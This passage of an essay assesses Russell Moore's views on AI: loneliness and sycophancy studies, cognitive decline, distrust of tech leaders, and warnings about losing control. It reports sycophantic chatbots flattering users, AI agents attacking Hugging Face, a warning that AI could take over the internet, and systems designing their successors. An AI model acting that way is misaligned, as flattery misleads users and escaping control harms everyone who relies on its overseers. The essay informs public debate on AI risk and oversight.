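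The team also found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Most had never used a companion app, and the average session was about five minutes, so they were very different from the men Moore's pastors describe.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who are closer to them. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The more involved people still were with their chatbots, the less time they spent with others in person (0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of involvement), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Moore predicted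 this pattern, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, and they measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey. The results could therefore also reflect people turning to chatbots after their friends moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not return for the second survey.

Moore's point about friction has better experimental support than his prediction about loneliness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a main experiment in which 1,364 Americans took part for three weeks. Some had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal matters with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point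 scale, an effect of 0.20). They spent just as much time with other people but seem to have enjoyed it less. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them (an effect of 0.18).

Moore writes as if every chatbot must echo its user, but the researchers changed how much theirs did by rewriting its instructions. A company could make a companion that disagrees with its users, though it might not sell. When 500 people tried all three kinds, 54.6 per cent preferred to keep talking to the one that agreed with them.

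The newest experiment supports Moore's case in a way he did not expect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

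Yet 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and a fifth had never used it socially. Without it, some of them asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. Moore worries about people who want a chatbot as a lover, but ordinary users may be losing company because they have less need to ask other people for help. The result calls for some caution, because participants knew which group they were in and more of the one-day group dropped out (26 per cent against 14).

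Testing Moore's prediction would require assigning lonely people to use a companion chatbot, or to give one up, for months, and none of these researchers did that. For now the prediction looks plausible for heavy users, with effects that are mostly small. Moore's claim of "will make our loneliness crisis worse" is stronger than the evidence supports.

### Thinking

Moore's August 2026 column on AI and the mind, excerpted at length on TaxProf Blog, grew out of *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age*, an Atlantic essay by his friend David Brooks. Political Wire's 2026 piece of the same title quotes the essay's guiding principle: "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable." According to the passage in The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?*, Brooks expects some people to use AI to think more and others, "maybe most people", to use it to think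 less. He fears the two groups will come to look almost like two species. This was a change from 2025, when he told Moore he did not think AI would transform American life as much as Moore expected.

Moore adopts the warning about what he calls a "cognitive underclass". He writes that people who let AI make reading, writing and thinking easier now will eventually lose the ability to do them. He says that Brooks "shows" this, but the passage about the two species is a forecast. Brooks came on Moore's podcast in July, and they talked about the kind of person who does well, someone with enthusiasm and will who does not try to optimise every task, according to the summary of The Russell Moore Show's *Do you have what it takes to thrive in the era of AI?* (2026).

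Moore adds that Christians should keep their minds in use because others depend on them. In Romans 12, Paul tells Christians to be transformed by "the renewal of your mind" and then describes them as parts of one body, each with gifts the others need. If a woman who teaches Bible classes in a prison lets that ability waste away, she therefore lets down the prisoners as well as herself. "Your brain does not belong to you," Moore writes. This is a better argument than Brooks's for anyone who doesn't much care about getting ahead, and it would still have some force for someone who has never read Romans.

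Moore advises people who sit down with the Bible and jump when the phone buzzes to admit it aloud to God: "I want to check my phone. Will you help me?" He says readers who can't see how a passage applies should stay puzzled for a while before searching for an answer. He also says he often finds out what he thinks only when someone asks him a question, because he is then too busy answering to manage his own thoughts.

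He had been thinking about this since at least the interview with Carr, where he said that Jesus used parables to bring people to perplexity. He was meeting young Christians who wanted to grow spiritually but did not know how to read a text or "get lost in the Gospel of Mark". Carr replied that attention is a skill that children have to learn and adults can lose. He added that a father who has a machine write his child's wedding toast gives up a chance to make sense of the occasion. Carr was not against AI in general, and thought a doctor and an algorithm could read an X-ray better together.

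Neither man cites a study showing that chatbots weaken the mind. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a faint hint that they might. Two weeks after it ended, the people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations. But people can feel competent without being able to write a good paragraph, and the difference was absent when the two weeks without AI ended.

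Moore refuses to turn this into rules. He quotes Paul's criticism of people who live by "Do not handle, Do not taste, Do not touch" (Colossians 2:21) and warns that a ban would only produce legalism. That is sensible, but it leaves his readers unsure which kinds of help are harmless. His own first sermon suggests an answer, because the book of sermon starters spared him some work, but he still had to stand up and preach, and he learned to do it. A student who has a chatbot quiz her on Mark gets that sort of help, unlike a pastor who has it write his sermon every week.

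## Does he trust the people building AI, and does he believe their warnings?

Moore does not trust the people who build AI. His main reason is theological, as he thinks they have a false idea of what a human being is. But by September 2026, he was willing to consider that they might be right about how dangerous their systems are.

### Musk, Altman and the serpent

A political crisis prompted his first long attack. In February 2025, Moore believed that Elon Musk and a few employees in their twenties had gained something close to a veto over laws and spending that Congress had passed. He had long expected technology platforms to cause a constitutional crisis indirectly, by polarising people, and had not expected the world's richest man to cause one in person.

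He blamed a "mechanistic view" of society, a phrase he took from Nicholas Carr. Carr had applied it to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, who called his social network a "graph", a term from the mathematics of networks. Moore found the same outlook in Sam Altman, who expected powerful AI to require changes to the social contract, and in Musk, who believes we almost certainly live in a simulation. Moore argues that people who think only measurable things count will come to see every limit as arbitrary, including legal and constitutional ones.

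In Genesis 3, the serpent promises Eve that she will not die and that she will be like God. Moore hears the first promise in the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson's claim that he can engineer his body to escape death. He hears an echo of the same chapter in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who answered the question of whether God exists with "Not yet."

The comparison suits those two men. The argument that a mechanistic view leads to contempt for law is much weaker. Many scientists think the mind is a kind of machine and still respect the constitution, and rulers who believed in the soul have overthrown constitutions. Moore's evidence is mostly about Musk, who has children by several women and gave one child a name like a serial number, but a man could do those things without any theory of data. Altman said that the structure of society would be up for "debate", which could be a forecast rather than a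 plan to impose anything.

Moore also quoted Musk's remark that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He used it to show what Musk thinks of human beings but did not address the threat itself, which he discussed 19 months later.

### Paul Kingsnorth and the demons

On 1 October 2025 Moore released his interview with Paul Kingsnorth, who had practised Wicca before he joined the Orthodox Church. Kingsnorth had just published *Against the Machine*, in which he attacks modern technology as a force that unmakes human beings. According to Moore's programme notes, Kingsnorth argues that technologies people treat as neutral conveniences may be spiritual weapons. He likens the internet to a giant Ouija board and sees AI as a way of summoning something.

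These are the guest's claims. The show's notes present them mostly as questions ("Are we summoning demons through our machines?") and add one argument in their favour: the idea may seem mad, but even the engineers admit that they do not fully understand what they have built. That is a poor reason to believe in demons. Engineers mean that they cannot trace how a trained network arrives at a particular answer, and doctors gave patients anaesthetics for generations without knowing quite how they worked. It is much more reasonable to worry about control, because it is hard to predict what a poorly understood system will do.

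Moore's language about unseen powers is more conventional than Kingsnorth's. Six weeks after the interview, in his column on chatbot companions, Moore wrote that the pull towards self-exaltation gets "driven along by unseen forces", and he cited Paul's "prince of the power of the air" (Ephesians 2:2). Most evangelicals believe that the Devil tempts people, which he could do with a chatbot as easily as with money. Kingsnorth makes the stronger suggestion that the machine itself may let a spirit in.

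### "There is no one to stop this"

In that November column, Moore also wrote, "There is no one to stop this," referring to erotic chatbots and to a newspaper report that Altman and others were funding companies that hoped to produce genetically engineered babies. He argued that the elderly members of Congress could not understand social media, let alone regulate it, 20 years after it began, and that the economy increasingly depended on a small group of "utopian entrepreneurs", who often owned the media as well.

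He was right that Congress was slow, but he overlooked everyone else who could hinder the industry. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, a Fortune article, that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. Many of the objectors were worried about their electricity bills, and none of this would stop a lonely man from turning to a chatbot. But the opposition shows that voters can obstruct very rich companies when they want to.

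Moore's podcast *The Bulletin* discussed the AI industry again in February 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made predictions about AI in a New York Times interview. The summary of Christianity Today's *AI Predictions, Climate Policy Rollback, and Obama's Belief in Aliens* lists Meghan Sullivan of Notre Dame as the guest on the ethics of those predictions and includes no opinion on them from Moore.

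### Babel, pride and panic

Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, and two days later Moore called it "a protest this Protestant can gladly join". Another evangelical response, Christian Daily International's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*, likewise rejects the pope's authority but says Protestants should listen to him. When Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said that such pronouncements were not part of a pope's role, Moore answered that there must be a higher authority on what it means to be human than the secretary of the interior.

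In Moore's summary, Pope Leo criticises a "technocratic paradigm" that values efficiency and control above human dignity. Leo contrasts two building projects in the Bible. At Babel, people build a tower to reach heaven, and God scatters them by confusing their language. Under Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined city together. Technology can likewise lead to domination or to communion. Moore agrees with the pope that the danger is more that people will "become more like machines" than that AI will become too humanlike.

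In the column, Moore finds two motives for building the Tower of Babel in a single verse, Genesis 11:4. The builders want to make a name for themselves, which is pride, and they are afraid of being scattered across the earth. He sees the same mixture in technology leaders who hope to live forever but build bunkers in case everything collapses. He concludes that the story is "not so much about arrogance as about panic".

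This explains, as greed alone does not, why people who say AI might kill everyone keep building it. If they fear that someone worse will build it first, that fear makes them go faster. But the story is also awkward for Moore. He calls God's confusion of the builders' language an act of mercy, which implies that being stopped was good for them. He does not say who should stop the people building AI now, and in the same column he argues against the most obvious way for the United States to try.

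### Banning the bomb

Moore thinks that a race to build AI without rules would "far exceed" the spread of nuclear weapons, because "Nuclear weapons, after all, cannot design other nuclear weapons." AI systems may be able to design better AI systems, which could then design even better ones. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people inside AI companies signed an open letter that, according to Fortune (2026), also warned of systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

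Yet he also writes that a congressional ban on AI would be like "banning the bomb", because other countries would keep their weapons and the United States and its allies would be at the mercy of China and Russia. He adds that the world economy may be "teetering atop the AI industry", and he calls Washington's deference to Silicon Valley partly "prudent". He gives reasons here, whereas in 2019 he had simply said that nobody would stop AI.

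Moore's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons has a serious weakness, though. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy because the government that keeps them can expect them to stay in their silos until it orders otherwise. If the fear is that AI systems will act in ways their makers can no longer direct or stop, the country that wins the race may be the first one its own system harms. The comparison works for AI weapons that follow orders, but Moore needs a different argument about the risk of losing control.

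He also considers only a complete ban by one country, which he admits is "the most extreme possibility". Governments never abolished nuclear weapons, but they agreed to limit their spread and allow inspections. The staff who signed the July letter wanted something similar. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, which would avoid the danger of one country disarming alone. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

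Congress could also act without a treaty, by making companies pay for the damage their systems do or by requiring outside experts to test a model before its release. American companies could keep building AI under either measure.

Moore discusses none of these options. His column omits the pope's request for "independent oversight" and legal frameworks. In his columns of February 2025, November 2025 and May 2026, he does not propose a rule or mention signing an appeal for one. He did sign the 2019 statement, whose signers wanted the public to help shape the rules but did not say what the rules should be. On more recent open letters, he could be confused with Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader.

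There is a conservative case for his reticence. In *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, an article for the Daily Signal, Jay Richards (2026) praises the encyclical but fears regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies help write rules that shut out smaller rivals. Richards is a Catholic and a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute. He points to a 2020 Vatican conference that produced a call for "new forms of regulation", with executives from IBM and Microsoft among the signers. He thinks a central body regulating AI for the whole world would almost certainly end up serving powerful interests instead of protecting weak ones.

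The objection should trouble Moore, who fears concentrated power and thinks Congress doesn't understand the technology. Legislators who don't understand an industry tend to ask it for help. But big companies oppose some rules. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. That opposition makes it hard to see an audit law as a favor to OpenAI.

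Richards also appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest body able to deal with a problem should deal with it. For many questions about AI, that would be a school board or a state. But no school board can deal with a system that escapes from a laboratory and spreads across borders, so under the same principle a higher authority should handle it.

### September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lichtenberg reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had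 no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

This came after a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. Amodei had then published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. According to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, he warned that within a year a more capable group with similar faults could hypothetically take over the entire internet. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of slowing down.

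Moore's column appeared on 16 September under the headline "AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth." According to its summary line, the heads of the leading AI companies agree that their systems are "almost beyond human control". The summary line ends with the question "Why does no one care?"

The summary line slightly overstates the facts. Amodei was describing what might happen within a year, and a chief executive can support a slowdown without thinking that his present systems are nearly out of control. Some politicians did care. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and 70 British MPs and peers from several parties asked their prime minister to work for an international ban on superintelligence. The complaint that no one cared is fairer if caring means passing a law.

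The headline is consistent with Moore's verdict in May that the pope was right about the most important questions AI raises and "the tech bros are wrong". For Moore, those questions are about what human beings are and what they are for, and someone can be wrong about them and still know when a machine is dangerous. In the May column he had already granted that Silicon Valley "points out things of which we should rightly be afraid", but he rejected its conclusion that everyone should therefore give more power to the people raising the alarm.

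Taking the warnings seriously makes it harder to defend Moore's claim in the May column that the greater danger was people becoming like machines. Hubinger estimates a one in ten chance that everyone dies within a decade. If he is even roughly right, that is surely worse than a generation of distracted and lonely people. Moore could reply that the two dangers are connected, because people who have lost their sense of what a human being is will not defend humanity very hard. He would still need to explain which danger to deal with first.

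### Should anyone believe them?

Gavin Merrifield, who heads the British group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" because the companies had become cautious just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. Bores similarly complains that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

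These are good reasons to distrust the companies, but they don't show that the danger is unreal. Tobacco companies lobbied for decades against rules on a product they knew was deadly. Merrifield's suspicion also applies better to a chief executive than to Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hubinger, who admitted that his employer lacks a plan. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is some evidence that the fear is sincere, though it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

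The size of the audience doesn't show whether the warnings are true, because repetition spreads true warnings as readily as false ones. Lichtenberg cites the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who describe how a belief can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that the people at Anthropic believe what they say but are mistaken. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of its goal and a request for the next step, carries out the answer, and repeats the process. Millions of programmers use such agents without much trouble. He thinks the trouble starts when a company gives an agent hacking tools, removes the model's safeguards, puts few limits on what the agent may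 do, and leaves it running unsupervised for days. His remedy is to stop racing to make that kind of agent more powerful.

In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that it would take many more technical breakthroughs, if it is possible at all. He dismisses the hope that AI will get there by improving itself as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. But the idea's age doesn't make it wrong, and he offers little evidence that it won't happen. That same month, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. Proving a theorem is a long way from taking over the world, but the result makes it harder to accept confident claims about what these models will never do.

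Newport's criticism weakens Moore's position less than it might seem, because a company can lose control of a system that is nowhere near superintelligent. Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence and expects more "cyber mayhem". He also shares much of Moore's diagnosis from February 2025, though he doesn't cite Genesis. He thinks the companies take such risks because their leaders hold a "technological salvation ideology" and hope to summon a "digital deity".

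### Other Christians that autumn

Moore seems readier to believe the companies' warnings than most of the Christian scientists who spoke to Evangelicals Now. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of human extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in evil hands. David Watts, a biophysicist, said the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. He argued that AI could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, and that rival groups of superintelligent robots would probably destroy one another.

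Watts's last point would do little to reassure people living near the war. Many Christians agree with his remark about materialism. Richards, for instance, cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer follows formal rules without understanding what anything means. Even if Searle is right, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without understanding what they were doing. Christians can therefore deny that a machine will ever have a mind, as Moore probably would, and still fear losing control of machines.

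Two of the ministers the newspaper interviewed also referred to Babel. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist at Durham University, said that people since Babel have used technology to seek fame and fortune and "to find security outside God", which is close to Moore's pairing of pride and fear. But Wilkinson applied the lesson to people predicting doom as well as to the companies, and saw hype on both sides.

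*AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (The Christian Post, 2026) warned that AI would intensify conflicts in an already badly strained international system. Primeau, making his Christian case for AI at the end of September, thought its most important effect might be to start a serious conversation about human nature. Moore wants that conversation too, but he complained in May that people were building AI without having it first.

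The scientists and ministers in Evangelicals Now agreed that Christians should not simply reject AI. Moore has said much the same since 2019. This is sensible advice for a pastor deciding what software to use, but choosing software wisely does nothing to stop a laboratory from losing control of an AI agent. Christians would have to support a particular law or treaty to help prevent that, and Moore has not said which one.
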